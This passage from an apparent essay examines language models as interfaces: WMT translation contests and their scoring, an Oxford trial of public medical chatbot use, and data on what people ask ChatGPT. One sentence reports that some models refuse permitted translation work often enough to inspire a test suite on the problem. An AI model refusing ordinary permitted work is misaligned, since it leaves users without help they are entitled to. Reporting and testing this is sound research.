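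A language model can also translate a whole document at once, so that a pronoun and the noun it refers to appear in the same input. The WMT organisers first asked each model to translate a complete document and keep its paragraph breaks, then gave it single paragraphs if that failed. GPT-4.1 translated 97 per cent of the material as whole documents, Claude 4 translated 68 per cent, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, translated 27 per cent. Some developers also have the model revise its own draft. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes an entry whose prompt asks the model to translate again and improve on its first version.

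### Telling the translator what you want

Suppose a clinic needs to translate an English vaccination leaflet into German, and someone writes: "Translate this for children of about ten. Use 'du', not 'Sie'. Say 'Piks' for 'injection' every time. Leave anything in curly brackets as it is." A translation engine with only a text box and a language menu would translate these instructions along with the leaflet. Some commercial engines let users choose formal or informal address and supply a glossary, which would cover two of the four requests. But developers have to anticipate each option, as with an Alexa intent, and few would think to add one for ten-year-old readers.

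For its 2026 contest, WMT (2026) announced that each text would come with instructions of this kind, and that ignoring them would count as a translation error. The organisers suggested four things to prepare for:

- formal or informal address
- a glossary to follow
- valid output in formats such as JSON or HTML, which other software has to read
- the writer's own way of expressing emotion, such as "yuhuuuuuu" or "WHAT?!?!"

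The best current models follow one instruction well when translating, but several at once less well. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its newest translation models, reports results on the team's own test, IFMTBench, whose 7,344 items cover glossaries, layout, code tags and style. With one instruction per text, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 91 out of 100, Gemini 4 Argon 93 and Claude Opus 5.5 87. With several, they scored 85, 84 and 76. An LLM did part of the marking.

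Language models also introduce their own failures. Tencent's earlier version, Hy-MT2, sometimes continued the source text instead of only translating it. Other models refuse to translate often enough that a test suite at the 2026 conference is titled "I'm Sorry, I Can't Translate That". Some models tuned for translation also expect instructions in a particular form. In the 2025 contest, the organisers gave every language model the same general prompt and warned that this might put such models at a disadvantage. A user who has to know the right wording has the same problem the Kents had with "enable".

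### Marking the errors

WMT uses two human rating methods. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), a rater marks each error in a passage, usually a paragraph, as minor or major and then scores the passage from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first should make the scores more consistent.

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark errors too and put each in a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, but they don't choose a score. A formula adds it up from the errors. Suppose the German instruction on a packet of tablets is "Nehmen Sie die Tabletten nicht vor dem Frühstück ein", which means that the patient should not take them before breakfast, and a machine writes "Take the tablets before the breakfast". Under a common set of weights, the translation costs 6.1 points:

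| Error | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" is missing | accuracy: omission | major | 5 |
| "the breakfast" | fluency: grammar | minor | 1 |
| no full stop | fluency: punctuation | minor | 0.1 |

WMT puts a minus sign in front of the score, so values closer to zero are better. A translation with six clumsy but harmless phrases would lose 6 points, almost exactly as many as this one, although it would be far better for the patient. Neither method explicitly rewards an especially good phrase.

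Raters also disagree. In 2025 the organisers measured how closely raters' scores rose and fell together, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is none. The figure was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic and 0.85 for Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, but only 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese. Raters agree more easily when some systems fail outright, as many did in Egyptian Arabic, than when every translation is fairly good and the remaining differences are matters of taste.

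### Why automatic scores mislead

Human rating is slow, so developers mostly use automatic metrics. The simplest, such as chrF, count the strings of letters that a translation shares with a human reference, much as ROUGE does with words in summaries. Metrics such as COMET and MetricX are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. Some need a reference, while others use only the source and the translation. The newest metrics use an LLM as the judge.

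For the 2025 contest, the organisers combined five such scores into one automatic ranking for most language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model built on Tencent's Hunyuan, came first in this ranking for every pair with human ratings except English to Bhojpuri. In the human ratings, it was in the top group only for English to Italian, English to Korean and Czech to Ukrainian. People gave its Egyptian Arabic translations 3.2 out of 100, although it had ranked first automatically.

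Kocmi and colleagues suggest this happened because the developers had trained the model to raise its scores on two automatic metrics closely related to those in the organisers' ranking. Many other teams generated several candidate translations and used a metric to pick one. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which the organisers published before the human results, had warned that automatic rankings might favour such systems. Human evaluators still ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT ahead of other systems of up to 20 billion parameters in ten language pairs.

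The metrics also rank translations differently. The organisers used each metric to sort the translations of each paragraph into ten bands. In about a quarter of cases, a translation's highest and lowest bands were at least six apart.

*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) tests how metrics score translations when the human reference is wrong. Each translation was scored against a clean reference and then against a damaged one, which should give a lower score. Most damage did lower it. But when a name was changed, for example by turning a painting by Vicente Siso into one by Pablo Picasso, chrF scored the translation higher against the reference with the wrong name 98 per cent of the time. The newer learned metrics did so in about a quarter of cases. The chrF figure looks suspicious because its scores rose by 43 points on average, far more than one changed name should cause. GPT-5.5 wrote the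 altered references and may have changed more than the names. The weakness in the learned metrics is more worrying, since a reader of the translation has no way to notice a wrong name.

### The ratings of 2025

The 2025 contest compared 60 systems, 36 from participating teams and 24 that the organisers collected. The collected systems were mostly language models, plus three online translation services. People rated the leading systems, usually about 18, in each of 16 language pairs. Professional translators or linguists rated six pairs, and a paid crowd from the company Toloka rated another six. University linguists, researchers and students rated three, and staff of the AI company Cohere rated the Italian pair.

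The organisers wanted texts that were hard to translate. The English ones were newspaper opinion pieces, threads from the social network Mastodon, automatic transcripts of YouTube clips and an amateur story. For news, social media and speech, they used software to predict which documents would be difficult and kept those. They then gave the raters the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most, so the scores are probably lower than the same systems would get on everyday letters and emails.

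The table shows the results for the 14 language pairs that people rated using ESA. ONLINE-B is a translation service that the organisers keep anonymous. A dash means there was no human score.

| ESA score out of 100 | Human translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | ONLINE-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | 77.0 | 1.7 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 82.8 | 67.2 |
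| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 83.8 | 84.0 | – |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 80.8 | – |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 72.2 | 60.2 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 68.0 | 51.8 |
| English to Italian | – | 79.4 | 79.0 | – |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 | 78.0 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | – | – |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 76.2 | – |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 92.5 | 90.6 |
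| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 87.9 | – |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 89.5 | – |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | 92.1 | – |

Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows, because each language pair had its own raters. In the two pairs rated by MQM, the human translation scored −1.9 against Gemini's −2.7 for English to Korean, and −3.5 against Gemini's −4.4 for Japanese to Chinese.

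The organisers group systems whose scores are too close for a statistical test to separate. If human translations are left out, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs. Human translations were in the top group for six of the 15 pairs that included them: Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese, Korean, and Japanese to Chinese.

No system was best for every language. Algharb, a 14-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained further for translation, was best for Chinese, and GPT-4.1 was best for Egyptian Arabic. For most passages at least one system scored above 90, but even the leading system often scored lower. Speech was the hardest material, probably because the models worked from automatic transcripts that contained errors. In Estonian, the best system scored 96.8 on the story and 71.0 on speech.

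### Language models against an online engine

Comparing Gemini with ONLINE-B, a translation engine, measures the improvement over what people already had. Gemini was ahead by 3.6 points in Serbian, 7.8 in Japanese, 18.6 in Estonian and 25.8 in Icelandic. A Serbian reader who switched from the engine to a chatbot would probably notice little difference in quality, but an Icelandic reader would see far fewer errors.

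The translation engine ONLINE-B scored higher than Claude 4 in Estonian (60.2 against 53.0) and Icelandic (51.8 against 47.8). Small open models varied widely. In Icelandic, Llama 3.1 8B scored only 10.5, but TowerPlus 9B, which its developers had tuned for translation, scored 57.4 and beat the engine. The size of the advance depends on the model and the language, and replacing a good engine with a small general-purpose model on a laptop would often make the translations worse.

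The comparison has two weaknesses. The organisers used their automatic ranking to decide which systems people would rate, so the table has human scores for ONLINE-B in only six pairs and none for the other two services. The company behind ONLINE-B also doesn't disclose how the system works, and it may now use a language model. NLLB, an encoder-decoder model that Meta trained for 200 languages, is a purer example of the older design. It scored 24.1 in Icelandic and 53.5 in Serbian, but its score of 75.6 in Bhojpuri was higher than those of both ONLINE-B and Cohere's much larger language model, Command A.

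Better translations also cost more. Translating the main test set cost about $251 with Gemini, which generated reasoning before each answer, compared with $32 for GPT-4.1 and $1.20 for Mistral 7B.

### "Better than human"

In the 2025 ratings, Gemini scored higher than the human translation in nine of the 15 language pairs that had one, shared the top group with it in Korean, and scored lower in the other five. These results give some support to the phrase "better than human", but only in comparison with the particular human translations in the contest.

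Several agencies produced the contest's human translations, because a different sponsor paid for each language, and the organisers had picked the texts for difficulty. Kocmi and colleagues caution that these professional translations may contain errors and may have been revised less than a sworn translation or a published novel. A machine that scores higher than them has done better than a competent agency's ordinary work.

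Kim and colleagues used MQM ratings from WMT's 2022 to 2024 contests to assess the quality of such references. Between 19 and 87 per cent of the reference passages had at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. The human translation came first in five of six pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024, when the two references for English to German came sixth and ninth among 19 systems. But in 2025 the human translation led outright from Japanese to Chinese and shared the top group in Korean.

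The ranking also depends on the rating method. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared methods on part of the 2024 material. Ranked by error count, the human translation came first under WMT's original annotations, Claude 3.5 when the researchers repeated the ESA procedure, and an entry from the dubbing company Dubformer under the researchers' own method. They conclude that machines now surpass the human reference in accuracy, though the changing order makes it hard to say by how much.

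Scoring translations by their errors favours a cautious translator. In the 2025 contest, the story got the highest scores of all, which surprised the organisers. It had not gone through the selection for difficulty, and they point out that a translation without mistakes can still miss the author's voice. One researcher with experience of human translation looked for good phrases as well as errors in Serbian versions of 40 documents, comparing a human translation with those of eight systems. About 4 per cent of the words in the human version were in exceptionally idiomatic passages, compared with about 3.5 per cent for Gemini and 1 per cent or less for most of the others. Gemini still did better than the human translator overall. GemTrans, a middling system in the official ranking, had the highest share, at 5.7 per cent, but also made many grammatical errors.

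That researcher also found that the official raters had missed words that don't exist in Serbian and marked correct passages as wrong. Serbian uses both the Cyrillic and the Latin alphabet, and the contest asked for Cyrillic. Some raters marked every word in a Latin-script translation as an error, but the scores they gave ranged from 10 to 90. Two systems that mostly wrote in Latin script may therefore have been better translators than their scores suggest.

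### The 2026 contest and the newest models

The latest WMT conference, held in Budapest in November 2026, used a considerably different human evaluation from the one in 2025. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a copy of the programme, lists the organisers' findings under the title "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". In a contrastive evaluation, which *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes, a rater judges several translations of the same text together. This should make it easier to tell good translations apart than scoring each alone. The evaluation is "dynamic" because the organisers choose what each rater sees so that people can rate all the entries except broken ones. WMT also planned not to publish an early automatic ranking, to encourage translators to start from machine drafts, and to leave many language pairs without a human reference.

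The 2026 texts also appear in Tencent's report, which compares its new models with the leading chatbots' models and three commercial engines. Tencent ran this test itself, with LLM judges instead of human raters. The first score in each cell below comes from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5, and the second comes from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The single sentences come from FLORES, a public collection that researchers have used since 2022, and the figures are for translation between English and 31 other languages.

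| Average score out of 100 | WMT26 documents | FLORES sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.5 / 81.7 | 95.2 / 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.2 / 81.3 | 95.1 / 93.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.1 / 79.2 | 94.6 / 92.3 |
| Hy-MT3 (30 billion parameters) | 85.6 / 81.1 | 94.8 / 91.4 |
| Microsoft Translator | 66.5 / 67.0 | 89.1 / 87.5 |
| iFlytek Translator | 60.3 / 59.2 | 87.1 / 85.0 |
| Volcano Translator | 51.5 / 51.8 | 86.2 / 84.4 |

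Microsoft's engine was 4 to 6 points behind GPT-6.1 Sol on single sentences and 15 to 23 points behind on the WMT documents. The documents are longer and harder, and many depend on context from one paragraph to the next. They also come with instructions, which ordinary engines can't follow, though Tencent doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the other differences. Ordinary engines are still a sensible choice for translating one plain sentence.

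The ranking among the language models is not very reliable. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, when it reasons first, has the highest overall average in the report, 94.1, but it was also one of the two judges who produced that figure. On the other judge's scores, it falls slightly behind GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, with all three at about 83. Both sets of judges scored the commercial engines well below the best language models, so that result is more reliable.

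Reasoning before answering helps, though the judges disagree about how much. It raised the average score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open model, from 86.0 to 92.1 with the first pair of judges and from 81.5 to 82.8 with the other. Tencent estimates that reasoning typically takes several times as much computing as answering directly, and in some cases more than ten times as much. Its own model, which doesn't reason first, came close to the leading models with a small fraction of the computing that the big open models need.

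Tencent compared its judging method with human judgement. On 651 Chinese and English translations, the method picked the better of two, according to an expert-revised standard, 59.9 per cent of the time. Ten annotators who had studied English averaged 54.7 per cent. Both figures are low, largely because good translations of the same text differ very little. The method's scores were steadier than the annotators', but consistent scores can still be wrong. Compared with human ratings at WMT26, the method was much better at ranking whole systems than at scoring single passages, as is also true of LLM judges of summaries.

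Even a strong translation model makes many mistakes on real texts. Tencent's judges examined 5,000 texts from actual use, across ten subjects such as law, medicine and sport. They found at least one mistranslation in 32 per cent of Hy-MT3's translations, a wrong or inconsistent term in 18 per cent, and something missing or added in 5.5 per cent. The share with a mistranslation was 56 per cent for the older Hy-MT2, which in one case translated a person's name, Xia Yuyu, as "the summer rains". The larger models did better than Hy-MT3 on HardMTBench, a set of specialist texts where it helps to know the subject.

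### Languages with less text

In the 2025 ratings, language models still trailed the human translation in Icelandic, which has few speakers and so relatively little text for training. Translators with 3 to 25 years of experience gave the human translation 87.5, ten points more than Gemini's and nearly twenty more than GPT-4.1's. Scores from LLM judges would not have shown this gap. When the organisers had GPT-4.1 and Command A assess the human references for 13 language pairs, the Icelandic reference got the second-lowest average.

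The human translation also scored highest in Egyptian Arabic, though GPT-4.1 was only 1.5 points behind. Nine systems scored below 4. The organisers report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in newspapers and official speeches, when the task called for the Arabic that people speak in Egypt. Many Egyptians could read such a translation, so a score near zero reflects the wrong variety more than nonsense. The systems still failed to do what the user asked, and a metric that isn't given the target variety is likely to miss this.

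Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, posed a more basic problem, because nobody at the time had a dependable way to tell whether a Maasai translation was any good. Gemini scored 9.8 and the professional human translation 9.6. The organisers call the quality largely unusable and note that systems often wrote Swahili, an unrelated language that many Maasai also speak. But the four raters hardly agreed, with an agreement score of 0.17, and a score below 10 for a professional translator suggests a problem with the translation, the ratings or both. The automatic ranking for Maasai relied only on overlap with that same human translation.

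Developers report rapid progress since then. Hy-MT3 covers 102 languages, up from 38. For translation between English and 64 languages with less text, its score rose from 67.8 to 92.7, against 79.4 for Microsoft's engine and 93.8 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Its developers tested their judging method on Chinese and English and on eight directions from the WMT contest, so the rise is less certain for the other languages. For translation between Mandarin and languages such as Tibetan and Uyghur, the two sets of judges gave GPT-6.1 Sol 92 and 72, so far apart that neither score is very reliable. iFlytek's commercial engine scored 77 and 64, higher than several open language models, which is consistent with the company's years of work on China's minority languages.

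WMT added Northern Sámi and two languages of northern Italy, Ladin and Ligurian, to its 2026 contest. Tencent left all three out of its test. One team built its English-to-Northern Sámi system by combining dictionaries and writing translation rules by hand, as engineers did before neural networks.

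## What users can and cannot get from a conversational interface

The tests of tool calls, summaries and translations mostly gave models complete requests and texts that researchers had prepared. Someone at home with a problem has to decide what to type and then how to interpret the reply. The strongest evidence against the weak claim, that language models are a real advance as interfaces, comes from a randomised trial in which members of the public asked chatbots for medical advice.

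### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios for the trial. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The three doctors agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions the patient should consider in each scenario.

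Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a course of action and named the conditions that led them to choose it. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups had to consult, at least once, a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which can search the web. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most relied on a web search or what they already knew. Each group gave 600 answers between August and October 2024.

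The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models, with the same two questions, 60 times per model and scenario.

| Per cent of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Participant's final answer included one | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |
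| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2 | under 44.2 | under 44.2 |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using a chatbot. If about a third of the chatbot users' answers included one, a little under half of the control group's would have. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. About 43 per cent of those answers were right, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how serious the case was.

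### Where the conversations broke down

The models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases when they were given the whole scenario, but in only about 69 per cent when a participant typed the prompts. Participants then left roughly half of those correct suggestions out of their final answers, so more correct answers were lost after the model had suggested them than before.

The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the information the model needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

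The models also made mistakes. Two of them focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One recommended calling part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. GPT-4o suggested that one rest in a dark, quiet room and told the other to go to the emergency department. Bean told The New York Times, for *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), that very small words make very big differences. That may be true, but the model also picks its tokens partly at random, so two conversations can't show how much of the difference came from the wording.

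Participants also struggled to pick out the relevant suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were relevant. This was only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

The models named the conditions when given the whole scenario, so gaps in their medical knowledge cannot explain why participants using them named so few. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, made this point to Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. These gaps explain more of the participants' poor choices about what to do, because the models working alone chose the right course of action only 56.3 per cent of the time. A participant who described everything and followed the advice exactly would still often have been wrong.

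The scenarios also helped the models considerably, because doctors had written them and included the details that matter in a sensible order. Patients do not describe their symptoms that way. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), a reply that draws on the trial, argues that people's poor descriptions of symptoms do not fully explain the failure. Training teaches a model to extend the text it is given, but not to notice what that text leaves out. A doctor who hears about a sudden headache will notice that the patient hasn't mentioned the neck, and ask about it. Knowing what to ask is a medical skill as well as a conversational one, so better screens and buttons alone would not have fixed the conversations.

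Exam questions and simulated patients, the usual ways of testing medical chatbots, did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues found several cases where a model scored over 80 per cent on exam questions about the same conditions, while people using it scored under 20 per cent. When they replaced the participants with language models playing the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than people did, and their scores for each scenario were unrelated to the real participants' scores.

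The trial is limited because participants earned £2.25 for imagining somebody else's illness, whereas a real patient would have more reason to persist and more reason to panic. They were also chosen to resemble the general adult population, so the results may not carry over to people with medical training. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial in which 68 students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 per cent of the time, against 32.4 per cent for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85 per cent of students with a model got it right, compared with none of those without. But training doesn't guarantee such a gain. Bean and colleagues cite earlier work in which doctors who used a model did only marginally better than doctors without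 one, and worse than the model alone.

### Vague messages and newer models

All three models in the trial are well behind current ones. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but thought it unclear whether the public would get better results with them. The newer tests use scripted or simulated patients, so they show how a chatbot responds but not what a real patient would do next.

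In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four medical cases that open with the kind of message people type (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). One patient writes, "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". Later messages show that she takes insulin, has skipped a dose and is breathing strangely, which suggests diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency. All three models first replied with advice on home care and a list of warning signs, and none asked about long-term illnesses or regular medicines. Another patient thought they had pulled a leg muscle, and all three models suggested treatment for a strain before asking about the risk of a blood clot.

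In nine of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The other three replies were to a patient who wrote "chest hurt", and all of them began with emergency warnings and questions. The models were cautious when the message sounded alarming, so the danger is in messages that sound harmless because the patient has already settled on a harmless explanation.

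Hua and colleagues then added a short instruction to ask the questions most likely to change the urgency before giving any advice. None of the 12 first replies started with home care. The instruction added no medical knowledge, so this is good evidence that much of the problem lies in how developers set up the conversation. But even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medicines in its first reply. The test is also tiny, with one run per combination, and the researchers scored the models on the same four steps that their instruction contained.

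The models skipped what doctors call taking a history. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's account alone matched their final one in 66 of 80 cases. A well-made form can do some of this too. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the symptom checker of NHS 111, the British health service's advice line, on ten simulated cases. The symptom checker flagged three emergencies on its opening page and asked between 8 and 22 questions about the others. ChatGPT asked one question in one case, and Gemini asked none. Of the 30 answers, 27 were still correct, but the chatbots had received a complete description each time. A chatbot can write a fluent answer even when information is missing, whereas an older system with fixed blanks has to ask for it, as Alexa did when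 someone ordered a cab without a destination.

### The work of writing a request

In *The Articulation Barrier* (2023), Nielsen bases his doubts about most people's writing on an OECD survey that tested the reading of nearly a quarter of a million people aged 16 to 65 between 2012 and 2017. At level 1, people can find a single fact, such as the phone number in a job advertisement. At level 2 they can make simple inferences, and at level 3 they can build up meaning across longer stretches of text. In most rich countries, about half of adults were at level 2 or below, compared with about a quarter in Japan and more than 85 per cent in Chile, Mexico and Türkiye.

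Nielsen found no large international studies of writing, so he reasoned from studies of reading. Because writing is harder than reading, he suspected that even more people would struggle to put what they want into prose. He guessed that 10 per cent of people in countries such as the United States could make advanced use of a chatbot, and he thought half the population could not use ChatGPT well. He presented these figures as rough estimates. OpenAI's claim of more than a billion users by August 2026 doesn't disprove them, because people can use a tool often without using it well.

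Newer evidence suggests that users' poor writing matters less than he feared. The messages in Hua's test had spelling mistakes and no punctuation, and the models understood them. The patients left out facts that they did not know were important, which highly literate people might also do. Literacy may still matter a great deal when users read the reply, because a person who cannot combine information across several paragraphs will have trouble with a long reply whose most important question comes last.

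Austin Henley, who designs software tools, made a broader objection in *Natural language is the lazy user interface* (2023), published two months after ChatGPT appeared. He argues that a chat box leaves users to work out what to ask, when and how to ask it, and what the response means, and then to repeat the process, even though "a user may not know what they don't know". He thinks a good interface lets people explore a problem step by step and nudges them along. He is open to language models, but wants software to give them the relevant context behind the scenes, so that a toolbar could adapt to the task or a user could point at part of the screen and ask for an explanation.

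Subramonyam and colleagues explain why this is hard in more detail. Norman's account of action includes a stage at which a person turns a goal into a definite intention, and they argue that designers have mostly taken that stage for granted. With ordinary software they could afford to, since the menus and buttons help people form intentions that the program can carry out. A chat box gives no such help. The resulting difficulty, which they call the gulf of envisioning, has three parts, and the headache at the cinema shows each of them:

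- Capability: the student may not know whether the chatbot can judge how urgent a headache is, or only list possible causes.
- Instruction: he may not know that he should mention how suddenly the pain began.
- Intentionality: he may not know what a good answer would look like, and so whether to be content with advice to take a painkiller.

Going back and forth with the model can help, but Subramonyam and colleagues warn that it can become slow guesswork. People also tend to fixate on the first example they see instead of exploring others, so the model's first answer may shape what the user wants.

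Many users discover more of what a model can do over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first 28 days. The company counts kinds of task cumulatively, so the number could not fall. The increase could mean that people enjoy exploring or that new users miss half of what would be useful to them, and both are probably partly true.

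### Checking what comes back

People who need a translation or a summary usually cannot check it against the source. If a model translates the instructions on a packet of German tablets and leaves out a "not", the patient reads "Take the tablets before breakfast", which looks like an ordinary instruction. Improving the model's phrasing would not help her, because the sentence is already clear.

A user who can't read the original can still partly check a translation. She can compare numbers, dates and names, which look much the same in many languages, and she can have a different system translate the original again. If she is writing in a language she doesn't know, she can have the text translated back into her own. This will often reveal a missing "not", but it will not reveal that a letter meant for Egyptian readers is in formal Arabic, or that a German letter to a landlord is too familiar,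 because those faults disappear when the text is translated back.

A reader can check a summary by looking up some of its statements in the source. Suppose a summary of a long contract makes 20 statements and one is false. If she checks five at random, she has a 25 per cent chance of finding it. For a 90 per cent chance, she has to check 18, which may be as much work as reading the contract. Links from each statement to the relevant passage make each check faster, but she still needs to make as many. Checking the statements also won't reveal a clause that the summary left out.

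It is hard to establish whether fluent wording makes people trust wrong answers. In the Oxford trial, one participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". Another withheld a symptom so they could use it to test the chatbot's suggestions, and some participants steered the conversation away from a mistake. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of research on health chatbots, describes surveys in which people were very willing to diagnose themselves with a chatbot, but also experiments in which they were less inclined to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's. Most of these studies asked people what they intended to do rather than observing what they did. The Oxford figures are better evidence on this point, and they suggest that participants mainly had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones,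 whatever they thought of chatbots in general.

### Questions, buttons and alternatives

Some of these problems would shrink if chatbots asked more questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran four studies with 163 people in all and built an assistant that asks for context before it answers. In a blinded, randomised comparison, participants rated it more helpful, relevant and tailored to their concerns than an ordinary assistant. They valued the questions even when an answer took several turns. The ratings don't show that participants made better decisions.

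Questions also have a drawback, because they spread a request over several messages, and language models do worse on requests that arrive in pieces. A developer could reduce this problem by having the software collect the answers and give them to the model as one complete request, while the user still sees a conversation.

Nielsen and Henley both want the text box to share the screen with other controls. In 2023, Nielsen gave the example of the writing assistant Grammarly, where people could type an instruction or click a button for a common one. He explained that graphical interfaces are easier because they show people what they can do. Ziems and colleagues describe similar research, including a visual programming environment in which users build complex chains of prompts. Buttons help most with tasks that many people share, since somebody has to think of each button in advance.

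By 2026, Nielsen wanted to go further and drop the assumption that users know what they want before they start. In *Intent by Discovery*, he argues that people are better at recognising a good result than at describing one, so software should help them find their intention by reacting to alternatives. Someone designing a web page might repeatedly choose the better of two drafts, or start with an overloaded version and delete from it. If she enlarges a picture, the software could infer that she cares about visual impact and adjust the rest of the page to match. If someone asks vaguely for a product launch strategy, the software might first ask whether she wants quick revenue or a well-known brand.

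This suits design work, where several results can be good and the user can judge them by looking. It would do little for the student with the headache, who can't recognise the right diagnosis among three. For consequential actions, Nielsen proposes instead that the software show its plan beforehand and provide a receipt afterwards, listing what it changed, what it assumed and what the user can still undo. He also wants it to mark uncertain parts of an answer, so that people know what to check more carefully. He expects checking to replace doing as the slow part of using a computer. He reports no experiments to support these proposals and predictions. Marking uncertainty also requires a system that can identify where it is likely to be wrong.

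### What people ask chatbots to do

If language models mattered mainly as interfaces, one might expect people to spend most of their time with chatbots working on their own texts. The best data comes from OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. They used a language model to sort about 1.1 million conversations on personal accounts, sampled between May 2024 and June 2025, and no person read the messages.

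| Kind of message | Share of all messages, per cent |
|---|---|
| Editing or critiquing text the user supplied | 10.6 |
| Translation | 4.5 |
| Summaries and arguments | about 4 |
| Seeking information | 21.3 |
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | 28.3 |

The first three rows make up two thirds of what the researchers call Writing, and about 19 per cent of all messages. Information and guidance account for about half. Between July 2024 and July 2025, Writing as a whole fell from 36 to 24 per cent of messages, while Seeking Information rose from 14 to 24. People were increasingly using ChatGPT in the way that Willison had called a mistake. Chatterji and colleagues describe this use as a very close substitute for web search.

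OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people see its product, but outside researchers found much the same pattern. For a paper also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 complete conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Practical guidance made up 28.8 per cent of conversations, information 22.0 and writing 21.5. The participants did paid online tasks for a living or on the side, so they do not represent their countries' populations.

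Local needs show up when the researchers group conversations without fixed categories. In Pakistan, the largest single topic was translation between Urdu and English, at 7.2 per cent of conversations. In India and Brazil it was health, which makes the Oxford trial's results more worrying. Many users also gave the chatbot a lot of background. One listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does, and a Nigerian user explained that an online seller had taken a large payment and stopped replying, then asked what to do. People with real problems may therefore say more than the trial's participants did, though nobody checked whether they mentioned the facts that mattered.

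People use chatbots differently at work. Writing made up about 40 per cent of work-related messages in July 2025. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) found that almost a quarter of the use of Microsoft's office chatbot was editing text and only about 10 per cent was general questions. OpenAI found in 2026 that people were more than twice as likely to ask ChatGPT to carry out a task or produce something at work as outside it. OpenAI's figures leave out company accounts and its separate programming tool, so they probably understate this kind of use.

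The strong claim therefore fits use at work fairly well and private use badly. Its defenders can reply that people may ask a chatbot for facts because asking is easy, even where a search engine or an encyclopaedia has better information. This is plausible because a user can describe her situation in her own words and get one answer addressed to it. But she would not keep asking if the answers were mostly useless, so the model's knowledge, or its access to the web, must be providing part of what she values. Counting what people ask about cannot show how large that part is.

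## Whether the interface can be separated from what the model knows

Researchers can test how much a chatbot depends on its own knowledge by withholding the source, supplying it, or training a model that never learned the facts.

### The same models with and without a source

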